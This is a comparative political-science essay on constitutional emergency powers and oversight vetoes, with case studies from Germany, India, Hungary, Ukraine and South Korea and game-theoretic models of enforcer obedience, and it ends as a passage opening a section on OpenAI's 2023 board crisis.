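Other constitutions ban amendments during an emergency. Spain's forbids starting the amendment process in wartime or during a declared emergency. Turkey had no such ban, and it adopted its presidential system during the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016. But a government can avoid such a ban by not declaring an emergency.

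### Germany's Constitutional Court in a state of defence

Germany added an emergency chapter to the Basic Law in 1968. It applies in a "state of defence", when an armed attack on the country is under way or imminent. If the Bundestag, the lower house, cannot meet, a Joint Committee of 48 members from the two chambers can legislate in its place. The committee may not amend or suspend any part of the Basic Law.

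Article 115g forbids anyone to impair the Federal Constitutional Court's "constitutional status" or its performance of its functions. The Joint Committee may change the statute that governs the Court only if the Court agrees that the change is necessary to keep it working. Under Article 115h, a judge's term that would run out during the state of defence continues until six months after it ends.

An emergency government therefore can't get a friendlier court by having the committee add seats or by waiting for judges' terms to expire. A judge's death or resignation would still create a vacancy, and a two-thirds majority in each chamber could amend Article 115g. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these rules are untested.

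For decades, the Court was in one respect better protected in war than in peace. In peacetime, a simple majority could have changed the number of judges and the length of their terms, because both were set by ordinary statute. Parliament moved these rules into the Basic Law only in December 2024. The rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds vote remained in the ordinary statute, so a future majority could still lower that threshold.

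### Court review in South Africa and Colombia

Section 37 of South Africa's constitution protects judicial review of a state of emergency. "Any competent court may decide on the validity of" a declaration, an extension, or any law or action that follows from it. Turkey, by contrast, barred its Constitutional Court from reviewing emergency decrees. Section 37 also bars Parliament from passing a law that excuses officials from liability for unlawful acts during the emergency.

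The section also requires a larger majority for later extensions. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the 400 members, or 201 votes, and every later one needs 60 percent, or 240. A governing party with 220 seats could extend an emergency once by itself, but it would need votes from other parties to extend it again, less than four months after the declaration.

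During the pandemic, South Africa's government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency under section 37 of the constitution. The statute let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in the Assembly, so the rising voting threshold in section 37 never applied. The state of disaster lasted just over two years, though courts still heard challenges to particular restrictions.

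Colombia's Constitutional Court reviews emergency decrees automatically. The government must send each decree to the Court the day after issuing it, and if it fails to, the Court takes up the decree anyway. Decrees are therefore reviewed even if nobody challenges them, whereas France's health emergency law of 2020 took effect without constitutional review because nobody requested it. Automatic review also means that opponents who fear the government don't have to sue it.

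But the decrees take effect before the Court rules. In 2023 the Court struck down an emergency that President Gustavo Petro had declared in the northern region of La Guajira, but it ruled three months after the declaration, when the 30-day emergency had already ended.

In December 2025 Petro declared an economic emergency after Congress rejected a plan to raise taxes, and his government then imposed taxes by decree. At the end of January 2026 the Court provisionally suspended the declaration, this time without waiting for its final judgment. The emergency's 30 days had already run out, but the suspension still mattered because the taxes could have lasted much longer. Automatic review seems to need the power of provisional suspension to work as a veto, because otherwise a government can collect taxes or make arrests while the judges deliberate.

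### Article 48 and the Enabling Act

The Basic Law's drafters had watched the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, end largely through its own procedures. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures and suspend basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could revoke any such measure by majority vote, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag.

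In July 1930 the Reichstag revoked a decree containing Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget measures. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the legislature the same day and issued a new version of the decree before the next Reichstag met. The Reichstag still had a legal veto over decrees, but its members now knew they could lose their seats for using it.

On 28 February 1933, the day after the Reichstag fire, Hindenburg signed an Article 48 decree suspending personal liberty and freedom of speech and assembly. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. The police arrested Communist deputies, among many others. On 23 March the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. Because the Act changed the constitution, two-thirds of the members had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it.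 It passed by 444 votes to 94.

The vote was far from free. None of the 81 Communist deputies could take part, and 26 Social Democrats were missing, some in custody or in hiding. Armed Nazi paramilitaries stood around and inside the building. The Nazis had pushed through a rule that counted deputies as present if they were absent without an accepted excuse, so that a boycott couldn't prevent a quorum.

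The arrests meant that the Catholic Centre Party could not stop the Act by refusing to support it, which gave its frightened deputies much less reason to refuse. If all 107 missing Communists and Social Democrats had come and voted no, and the Centre's 72 deputies had joined them, the Act would have received 372 of 645 votes, or 57.7 percent, and fallen short of the required two-thirds. Neither change alone would have defeated it. With the 107 present but the Centre still in favour, it would have received 444 of 645 votes, or 68.8 percent. With the Centre opposed but the 107 still absent, it would have received 372 of 538, or 69.1 percent.

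Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 barred the cabinet from abolishing the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. The cabinet abolished the Reichsrat anyway in February 1934. Keeping to legal forms had probably been most useful at the start, when it gave judges and civil servants a reason to carry out the new government's orders.

### India from 1975 to 1980

India's parliament removed judicial review in stages. On 12 June 1975, a High Court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's 1971 election to parliament for breaches of electoral law. On 25 June, the president declared an emergency on her advice, and the police began arresting opposition leaders that night. Parliament then amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing emergency declarations. The Israel Democracy Institute notes that India later reversed this change.

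The 39th Amendment came into force in August, the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear Gandhi's appeal. It took disputes over a prime minister's election away from the ordinary courts and declared her election valid. In November the court struck down the clause that did this, relying on the "basic structure" doctrine, which it had adopted by seven votes to six in 1973. Under that doctrine, parliament may amend any part of the constitution but not destroy its essential features, and judges decide what those features are.

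The judges had established that they could block a constitutional amendment, but Gandhi still kept her seat. Parliament had also rewritten the electoral law retroactively, and the Court accepted the new version.

India's Supreme Court deferred completely to the government on detention. The government had suspended the right to go to court over the loss of personal liberty, but several High Courts held that judges could still ask whether an official had followed the detention law. In April 1976, in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla*, the Supreme Court ruled by four to one that judges could not, even if the official had acted illegally or in bad faith. H. R. Khanna dissented. The following January, the government passed him over for chief justice, although he was next in line.

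India's Parliament adopted the 42nd Amendment in late 1976, while many opposition members were in jail. It barred courts from questioning a constitutional amendment on any ground. If that rule had lasted, a two-thirds majority could have abolished any oversight body without judicial review.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost it. The new government's 44th Amendment (1978) let courts review emergency declarations again. It also required the cabinet's written advice before a declaration, approval by two-thirds of those voting in each house within a month, and a fresh vote every six months to extend the emergency. The amendment barred suspending enforcement of the right to life and personal liberty, even in an emergency.

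The amendment threshold also made it harder to undo the changes to the constitution. The new government lacked two-thirds of the upper house, where Gandhi's party rejected some of its proposals, and the ban on questioning amendments in court remained. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1980 using the basic structure doctrine. During the Emergency, the doctrine had given judges a legal reason to resist but couldn't make them do so. It was very valuable once they could apply it without fear.

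### A veto over Hungary's budget

Entrenchment can also preserve the influence of a government that voters have removed. The three members of Hungary's Fiscal Council are its chair, the governor of the central bank and the president of the State Audit Office. Under the constitution Fidesz adopted in 2011, the country's president appointed the chair for six years. The governor also served six years, and the head of the audit office served twelve. László Windisch took over the audit office in 2022, so his full term would run until 2034.

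Until July 2026, parliament could not adopt a budget without the Council's approval. The Council could refuse if the budget would take public debt above 50 percent of GDP or increase debt that was already above that level, according to *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS. The Council's 2025 work plan (Költségvetési Tanács, 2025) shows that later changes to a budget needed approval too.

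A refusal by the Council could bring down the government, because the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. For example, a new government might take office in May and submit its first budget in the autumn. If the Council refused both that budget and a revised version, a president chosen by the previous majority could force a new election from April, less than a year after the last one.

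The debt rule left the Council more discretion than it might seem. Suppose debt is 75 percent of GDP, and the deficit will add another 5 percent of this year's GDP. If the economy grows by 7 percent in money terms, the ratio falls slightly to 80/107, or 74.8 percent. If it grows by 6 percent, the ratio rises to 80/106, or 75.5 percent. A one-point difference in forecast growth can therefore determine whether the budget is lawful, and a hostile council can easily find a lower forecast.

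The Fiscal Council can also accept an optimistic forecast. In June 2025 it considered the Orbán government's forecast of 4.1 percent growth achievable, though subject to significant uncertainty. It approved the 2026 budget while raising concerns, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian Parliament approves 2026 budget amid mounting fiscal risks*. The State Audit Office of Hungary (2025), whose president sits on the Council, had told parliament that calculations supported the bill.

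By August 2026 the growth forecast had fallen to 2 percent and the deficit target had risen from 3.7 to 7.5 percent of GDP, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government unveils amendments to 2026 budget* (2026). Much of the overshoot came from spending before the election, which the Council itself criticised, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's Fiscal Council warns severe austerity needed after election-year spending binge*, so the figures don't prove that the Council was doing Orbán a favour. However, the Council had doubted the forecasts in 2025 and still did not use its veto to block the budget.

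### Hungary after the April 2026 election

In April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Fidesz and won more than two-thirds of the seats. Parliament adopted the 17th Amendment to the constitution on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). One line of the text, Országgyűlés' *Magyarország Alaptörvényének tizenhetedik módosítása* (2026), repeals the Council's veto. Tisza did this without waiting to see how the Council would behave because, according to Ilona Gizińska's analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026), the government feared that Fidesz appointees could block the budget and so bring about the dissolution of parliament.

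The veto would have faced its first test within weeks, when the government revised the 2026 budget in August and forecast that debt would rise from 74.6 to 77.5 percent of GDP. Under the old rules, the revision would have needed the Council's approval, which the Council could refuse if debt was rising while above the 50 percent limit. Even an honest council might have felt obliged to refuse, so the repeal removed a real limit on borrowing along with the partisan threat.

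The Council, now only advisory, raised no substantive objection to the revision but warned of several risks. On 29 October it unanimously decided that it had no fundamental objection to the 2027 budget either, according to *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács* (Székely, 2026). Its three members were Windisch, Gábor Horváth and Mihály Varga, who had been Orbán's finance minister before moving to the central bank. They also welcomed the government's decision to submit the budget in autumn, because drafting it in spring and summer had made forecasts less reliable.

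The State Audit Office was somewhat more critical. Portfolio's *Aknákat találtak a Tisza-kormány költségvetésében* (2026) reports that the office accepted the overall growth forecast of 2.4 percent but thought the expectations for consumption, investment and exports optimistic. It identified risks of nearly 100 billion forints in revenue and 185 billion in spending. The spending risks included 135 billion for an EU fine over migration, which the budget assumed would go away. Identifying such risks is normal work for an audit office, and it did not stop the budget.

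Other holdovers did not block the government either. In June, President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected, asked the Constitutional Court whether a constitutional amendment could end officials' terms early. Seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda, according to Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). Sulyok then signed the amendment that ended his own term, DW reported.

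The officials in these posts may well have avoided obstructing the new government because they knew Tisza had the votes to change the constitution, so their restraint does not show that the fear of obstruction was exaggerated. A government with 55 percent of the seats could not have repealed the veto, and the Council would have known that. Entrenched appointees are most dangerous to a new government with an ordinary majority, which is what most election winners get.

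### Removing captured appointees

The amendment that removed the Fiscal Council's veto also restored the Constitutional Court's full power to review tax and budget laws. Fidesz had restricted that power for as long as debt exceeded half of GDP, and debt stayed above that level the whole time the restriction was in force. The amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for the court's judges, which ended the terms of four of the 15 on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt.

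The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that had long criticised Orbán, accepts that it can be right to remove judges and presidents before their terms end, even though autocrats do the same. Its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) treats protection from removal as a means of preserving the rule of law, so officials who have helped to dismantle the rule of law may lose that protection. Drawing on the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's body of constitutional experts, the Committee sets conditions for removal: the government must publish clear reasons and consult widely, the harm to the people removed must be proportionate, and an independent procedure must choose their successors.

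Magyar's government did poorly on the first two. It gave the public five days to comment, although the Committee reads Hungarian law as requiring at least eight. The explanatory note on Sulyok's removal cited a serious loss of public trust without specifying what he had done. The government could have made the better argument that ordinary impeachment would have gone to the Constitutional Court, which also needed reform because the previous majority had chosen its members.

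The Committee also wanted to go further than an age limit, which removes judges regardless of how they got their seats. It recommended ending the terms of every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement and letting them stand again under new rules. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), three of its lawyers, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, call this an objective criterion. It would have avoided a debate about the merits of each judge's rulings, but it would also have removed many more judges at once.

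The weakest part of the reform is the way it chooses successors. Parliament still elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, so Tisza, which has a two-thirds majority, can fill the vacancies without the opposition's consent, as Fidesz could. Gizińska points out that any later government with such a majority could use the early removals as a precedent. A twelve-year limit on serving in parliament adds to the suspicion of partisan motives, because it will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 current members from standing again and has little to do with restoring independent courts.

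A milder solution was probably available for the Fiscal Council. Its veto threatened the government because it was combined with a dissolution deadline. If the previous year's budget had continued automatically after a veto, the Council could have stopped new borrowing without being able to force an election. Parliament could also have added members chosen by the opposition. Either change would have kept some outside check on the government, which now faces only a warning when it borrows.

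### How often governments obey constitutions

In *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt compare written rules with government behaviour in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Compliance rose over the long run, mostly around 1990. Democracies complied more than autocracies, and military dictatorships complied least. Countries also complied more if their constitutions allowed the dismissal of a head of state or government for breaking constitutional rules. The threat of dismissal might explain this, but countries that already intend to obey their constitutions may also be more willing to adopt such a clause.

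A government can score high on constitutional compliance and still repeal an oversight body's veto, because a repeal that follows the amendment procedure, as Hungary's 17th Amendment did, breaks no constitutional rule. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) gives a better idea of how often rulers evade a limit by lawful means. It examined presidents who had reached the end of their permitted time in office since 2000. About a third tried to stay, and none of them simply ignored the constitution. About two-thirds of those who tried to stay sought to amend it, and others asked friendly courts to reinterpret it, as Bukele's allies did in El Salvador.

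Many of these attempts failed, most of them after widespread popular resistance and seldom because of courts. Colombia was an exception. In 2010 its Constitutional Court struck down a law calling a referendum on whether President Álvaro Uribe, who was very popular, could run for a third term. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

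## Why rulers sometimes obey a veto

In 2010, Colombian judges denied President Álvaro Uribe a third term, and he obeyed them even though he commanded the army and they had no soldiers. Scholars disagree about how much the law explains such obedience.

### Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule

Carl Schmitt thought the law could do little to restrain a ruler in an emergency. His *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that lawmakers cannot foresee an extreme emergency, so no rule can settle in advance when one exists or what it will require. In his view, a constitution can at most name the person who will act, and whoever decides that the normal rules no longer apply stands above them, including any rule about vetoes.

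Schmitt was not neutral, since he defended broad presidential powers under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution and joined the Nazi party in 1933. But his argument also has a weakness unrelated to his politics. A president's announcement of an exception has no practical effect until soldiers, police and clerks act on it, and they too have to decide whether the exception is real.

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule take a milder view in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that courts and legislatures know too little and move too slowly to control a modern president in a crisis, and that the statutes meant to do so are full of loopholes. They think presidents still face real political limits, because they need votes, public approval and a reputation for honesty. A president whom people distrust may even choose to accept limits to be believed, for instance by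 appointing members of the other party.

In the American surveillance dispute of 2004, President Bush gave way to threatened resignations and not to the wiretapping law, which seems to support Posner and Vermeule. Yet the officials objected because they thought parts of the programme were illegal, and without the law they would have had no agreed point at which to refuse. The best reply to Posner and Vermeule is that political pressure may be what restrains rulers, but law can help officials organise that pressure.

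### When obedience pays

Suppose a president wants to enforce a decree that a court has annulled. If he succeeds, he gains 30 units of power. If too many officials refuse to help, he loses 70, because parliament may impeach him or prosecutors may charge him. Let q be the chance that too many refuse. His expected gain from defying the court is 30(1 − q) − 70q, or 30 − 100q, so he does better to obey if q is above 30 percent.

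In general, a ruler obeys when qL is greater than G. G is the gain from defying the veto, q is the probability that enforcers refuse to cooperate, and L is the loss if they refuse, counting both the punishment and the missed gain. In the example, G is 30 and L is 100.

A ruler who expects to go to prison after leaving office is much harder to restrain. Staying in power might be worth 90 to him, while a failed attempt would leave him only 10 worse off than he already expects to be. L is still 100, but he will defy the veto unless q is above 90 percent. Rulers can also lower q by replacing officials with loyalists or, perhaps eventually, by automating the officials' work.

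The inequality leaves out conscience. Uribe may have obeyed because he thought he should, which in these terms means defiance was worth little to him. The inequality also depends on the ruler's estimate of q, and rulers who surround themselves with loyal advisers may badly misjudge it.

### How a clear rule changes what enforcers do

An official who alone refuses an illegal order usually just loses his job. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) therefore treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both resist an abuse, the ruler backs down or loses power, but a group that resists alone suffers for it and achieves nothing. The groups may also disagree about what counts as an abuse, especially if the ruler harms one and shares the proceeds with the other.

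The same problem arises among enforcers. Imagine that a president orders a general and a police chief to close parliament, and needs only one of them to obey. If both refuse, the plan fails and each gains 2. If only one refuses, he goes to prison and loses 5. Obeying is worth 0. If the general thinks the police chief will refuse with probability p, the expected value of refusing is 2p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

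If the law on closing parliament is vague, the general may think it as likely as not that the police chief will consider the order legal. His expected payoff from refusing is then −1.5, so he obeys. The police chief obeys for the same reason, even if both privately think the order is wrong.

Suppose the constitution plainly forbids closing parliament, and each man is 80 percent sure that the other reads it that way. Refusing is then worth 0.6, so either man will refuse if he reads it that way himself. If the two readings are independent, the chance that both refuse is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The president in the earlier example obeys when q is above 30 percent, so the clear rule deters him without changing any reward or punishment.

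The president can respond with a bribe. If obeying now earns a bonus worth 1, each man needs to be 86 percent sure that the other will refuse before he does so himself, and 80 percent is no longer enough. Clear law therefore helps most when the ruler has little to offer in bribes.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) extend the idea to legal order in general. People punish wrongdoing by withdrawing cooperation, and they can coordinate this only if some institution defines what deserves punishment. The model predicts that this coordination will work only if the rules have qualities such as clarity, stability, openness and universality. Hadfield and Weingast admit they do not yet know how to build such an order in a country that lacks one.

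### Why a ruler may want limits

In the discussion so far, the ruler accepts limits only out of fear. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that even an autocrat may want them. In his model, leaders fight for control of an island with the help of captains. The captains fight only if they expect a share of the island's income afterwards, but a leader who has won is tempted to keep it all.

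In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, and a new challenger appears every five years on average. Each rival has 30 captains. To match them, a leader must promise 30 captains 2.5 a year each, or 75 in total. If he keeps that promise, his future income is worth 100 in present terms. If he pays nobody and keeps the full 90 until the next challenger defeats him, it is worth 360. Since he would gain more by breaking the promise, no sensible captain would believe it.

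The leader's promise to share income with his captains is believable only if they can bring him down immediately when he cheats. If they all hear about the cheating but can only desert him at the next battle, he will probably have kept their share for years by then. When they can remove him at once, cheating is worth nothing to him and honesty is worth 100. He can therefore raise an army because he has given his supporters the means to remove him.

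This result matters for vetoes because it suggests that a penalty that comes years later may deter very little. But the "court" in Myerson's model is a gathering of the leader's backers. It protects the captains' pay and does nothing for the other islanders. The leader's interest in limits also weakens after he wins. With no current challenger, he would rather pay about 23 captains than 30.

A ruler who accepts limits under duress has even less reason to keep them. In June 1215, with rebels holding London, King John of England agreed to Magna Carta, under which a council of 25 barons could seize his castles if he broke its terms. About ten weeks later, the pope annulled it at John's request. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists conditions that economists think a constitution must meet to hold without an outside enforcer, including that its limits are public and clear and that both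 the ruler and the citizens benefit from it.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, ask why most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party. They argue that a dictator's allies can't easily see whether he is cheating them. If he says revenue has fallen and there is less to share, he may be lying. A council that meets regularly and follows fixed rules lets them check, so they are less likely to rebel over a false suspicion. An audit office could presumably do the same.

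A council in which a dictator shares power with his allies lasts only while they can credibly threaten to rebel. Boix and Svolik predict that the dictator will abandon it once power shifts far enough in his favour, and they find support in data on legislatures in dictatorships and in the history of the Soviet Politburo. The unanimity rule of Chile's junta, whose four members each commanded an armed force, fits the theory well.

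Boix and Svolik disagree with Myerson about what makes the threat to act against a ruler credible. Myerson, like Weingast, thinks it depends on whether people expect one another to act. Boix and Svolik think that when the stakes are this high, shared expectations matter much less than how power is distributed and what each person stands to gain. If they are right, a clearly written veto will do little to restrain a ruler who already controls the army.

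Boix and Svolik's model still leaves some room for law. If all the allies know what a challenger is offering, and know that the others know, then for a wide range of offers a rebellion's success depends entirely on what the allies expect of one another. Boix and Svolik eliminate this range by assuming that each ally learns of the offer privately and imperfectly. That assumption is realistic for a palace plot but much less so for a parliamentary vote on live television. Clear and public rules can decide close cases, though the balance of power probably settles lopsided ones.

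### Ukraine, July 2025

By July 2025 Ukraine had been under martial law for more than three years and could not hold elections. Two independent bodies dealt with high-level corruption. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates it, and a specialised prosecutor's office (SAPO) takes the cases to court. Neither can veto a government decision, but their case shows whether oversight bodies can keep their independence under emergency rule, and a body with a veto needs that independence too.

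On 22 July parliament passed a law that put NABU and SAPO under the prosecutor general, a political appointee, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it the same day. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Following street protests, Zelensky signs law restoring independence of anti-graft bodies* (2025), the law let the prosecutor general give NABU binding instructions, move its cases to other agencies and hand SAPO's powers to other prosecutors. Supporters said the law would counter Russian influence in the two bodies.

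Protests began that day and spread to Lviv, Odesa and Dnipro. They were the largest since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to JURIST's *Ukraine parliament restores anti-corruption agency independence following mass protests*. Two days after signing the law, Zelensky proposed a bill to reverse it. Parliament passed the bill on 31 July by 331 votes to none, and it took effect the next day.

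Foreign funders had also threatened to withdraw money. *Ukraine*, an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that the European Union warned Ukraine it could lose payments from a loan scheme backed by the interest on frozen Russian assets. Lending from two European development banks was also at risk, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it could withhold $4.8 billion. The government relied on foreign aid to fight the war, so it stood to lose a great deal.

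Zelensky seems to have misjudged how much resistance the July bill would meet. OSW concludes that the government failed to anticipate either the protests or the strength of the Western response. Some legislators were also mistaken. One member of Zelensky's party told the Kyiv Independent anonymously that most of them had thought the bill was coordinated with American and European partners. They had voted for it partly because of this false belief, which the public reaction corrected within days.

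The reversal was incomplete because prosecutors outside SAPO did not get their independence back, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky restores anti-corruption agencies' independence* (2025). The prosecutor general could still dismiss senior prosecutors by reorganising their units, take cases from prosecutors for review, and give orders to investigators without going through the prosecutor. During martial law he could also fill top posts without a competition. Serhiy Gorbatuk, a former senior prosecutor, said that these prosecutors' independence had existed only on paper even before July. The 31 July law also required NABU's officers to take polygraph tests.

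A better test of the two bodies came that November, when NABU exposed an alleged kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company that implicated a former business partner of Zelensky's. Later that month its officers searched the home of Andriy Yermak, the president's chief of staff, and he resigned the same day. The bureau could evidently still pursue people close to the president.

### South Korea, December 2024

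President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His party held only 108 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, and the opposition had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. Yoon has maintained that he meant only to warn parliament.

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, but the president must end it if a majority of all members of the Assembly demand it. The veto therefore needed 151 votes. Martial law may restrict the press, public assembly and the powers of the executive and the courts, but the article gives the president no authority over the legislature. Yoon's commanders nevertheless issued a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the military also had instructions to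 seize the Assembly and the election commission.

Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and some legislators climbed the fence. Crowds gathered outside while parliamentary staff blocked the corridors with furniture. Shortly after 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. If the police had kept out 40 of them, the Assembly would have been one vote short of passing the motion.

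Several officers delayed or did not carry out their orders. The helicopters carrying special forces arrived about forty minutes late because an operations officer would not clear them to enter restricted airspace without knowing the purpose of the flight. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, later said he had been ordered to drag legislators out of the chamber and had not obeyed because the order was plainly illegal. A colonel from the unit that defends the capital testified that he had told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

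Other enforcers did help Yoon. Police tried to keep legislators out, and soldiers broke windows to get into the building. But troops began to leave soon after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon announced, at about 4:30 a.m., that he would lift martial law. They were already acting on the Assembly's decision, so by the time of his announcement he had few means left to defy it.

Removing Yoon from office was harder. Impeachment needed 200 votes, including at least eight from his own party. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because almost all of his party's members boycotted the vote. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, and his powers passed to the prime minister while the Constitutional Court considered the case.

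Three of the court's nine seats were vacant, and removing a president required six votes, so a single dissent would have restored Yoon to office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies, so the Assembly impeached him too, and his replacement appointed two more judges. On 4 April 2025 all eight judges voted to remove Yoon. They found that his decree lacked legal grounds and that he had not followed the required procedures.

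On 3 January 2025, about 200 people, including Yoon's bodyguards, blocked investigators who had come to his residence with a court-issued arrest warrant. Investigators returned with a much larger force on 15 January and met little resistance when they arrested him.

### The criminal judgments

Courts have since ruled in several cases against Yoon:

- In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to the Assembly to paralyse it and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). He has appealed, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)).
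- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. This judgment is final, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.
- On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut a 30-year sentence to 23 years in a case about drones that Yoon had sent over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). His defence minister also received 23 years, and a military intelligence commander 10.
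- In November 2026 the Supreme Court made his acquittal on a perjury charge final, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges* (2026).

The perjury case was about whether Yoon had planned to hold a cabinet meeting before the declaration. The appeal court thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum legal requirements for martial law (The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026)). Several people at the meeting testified that he only informed them of his decision, and he had notified nine other members too late or not invited them at all. He apparently wanted the form of a cabinet meeting without the discussion, whereas Schmitt's sovereign would need neither. Yoon may well have thought that his commanders would be more willing to act if the paperwork looked right.

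The sentences raise L for any future president who considers a similar attempt, and for the ministers and generals who would have to help. But Yoon gave way after six hours and still received a life sentence. If retreat brings the same punishment as defeat, a president who has already sent in the troops may be less willing to withdraw them.

### Law, publicity, speed and money

Law contributed far more in South Korea than in Ukraine. A Korean officer only had to know whether 151 members had voted, and he could expect other officers to know too. He did not have to judge whether the country faced a real emergency. In Ukraine, parliament had passed the July law and the president had signed it, so officials who followed the law would have helped the government. The protesters and foreign governments drew their common standard largely from Ukraine's commitments to the European Union, which it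 hopes to join.

Yoon had faced a hostile majority for months without having to give way. Article 77 let that majority make a single decision, with a known threshold, that soldiers could act on the same night. Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that Yoon was unpopular and that politics would have defeated him anyway, given the majority against him. Perhaps it would have, eventually. The article might also have achieved nothing if his own party had held 151 seats.

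Publicity mattered in both South Korea and Ukraine. Yoon announced martial law on television, and legislators broadcast themselves entering the parliament building, so everyone involved could see that others were resisting. The Ukrainian parliament streamed its 31 July vote live, for the first time since the invasion began.

Speed was crucial in Seoul, where a few more hours might have let the army secure the chamber and arrest opposition leaders. It mattered less in Kyiv, where the prosecutor general had nine days to take over cases but could not have dismantled two agencies in that time. The protests still benefited from starting on the day of the vote, before the change had become routine.

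Foreign money was probably decisive in Ukraine, or close to it, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the protests. OSW thinks the protests emboldened Western governments, and the threat to Ukraine's funding gave the protesters a stronger case. In South Korea, foreign aid played no part. Threats to funding have a mixed record elsewhere. The European Union withheld billions of euros from Hungary from 2022. Orbán, who unlike Zelensky could afford to lose the money, conceded some changes to the courts but kept control of most other institutions.

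### The limits of two successes

Both cases are famous because the ruler gave way, so they are a poor guide to how often rulers do. El Salvador's constitutional judges also ruled promptly and publicly against their own removal in 2021, and the law was reasonably clear there too. But the police sided with Bukele, so q was close to zero.

The obedience condition implies a further bias. A ruler who correctly expects enforcers to refuse will not try, and one who correctly expects them to cooperate will succeed. Dramatic reversals therefore happen mostly when a ruler misjudges whether enforcers will cooperate, as both Yoon and Zelensky seem to have done. A better-informed ruler might have replaced the doubtful commanders first, or passed the law in smaller pieces.

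South Korea also had the advantage of an unusually long-lasting democratic constitution. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast estimate in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (2012) that half of all democratic constitutions fail within sixteen years. If the risk of failure stayed constant, only about 20 percent would last 37 years, as South Korea's had by 2024. South Korean officers had spent their whole careers under the same constitution and could guess how their colleagues would read it. In a younger democracy, the same article might be just as clear without giving anyone that confidence.

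Of the five countries the Israel Democracy Institute compared, South Korea is the only one that V-Dem still rates as a democracy. In Turkey and Venezuela, the ruling party had spent years placing loyalists in the police, the courts or the army before its most sweeping use of emergency powers. Yoon had promoted some loyal generals, but he had been president for only two and a half years. This difference supports Boix and Svolik's emphasis on the balance of power. It also leaves open whether Article 77 would have stopped a president with ten years to prepare.

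## Safety boards inside AI companies

A chief executive depends on enforcers too, mainly engineers, investors and suppliers of computing power. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but pressure from these groups got him reinstated.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole enterprise. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it. *What AI Labs Can Learn from Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts that he returned days later.

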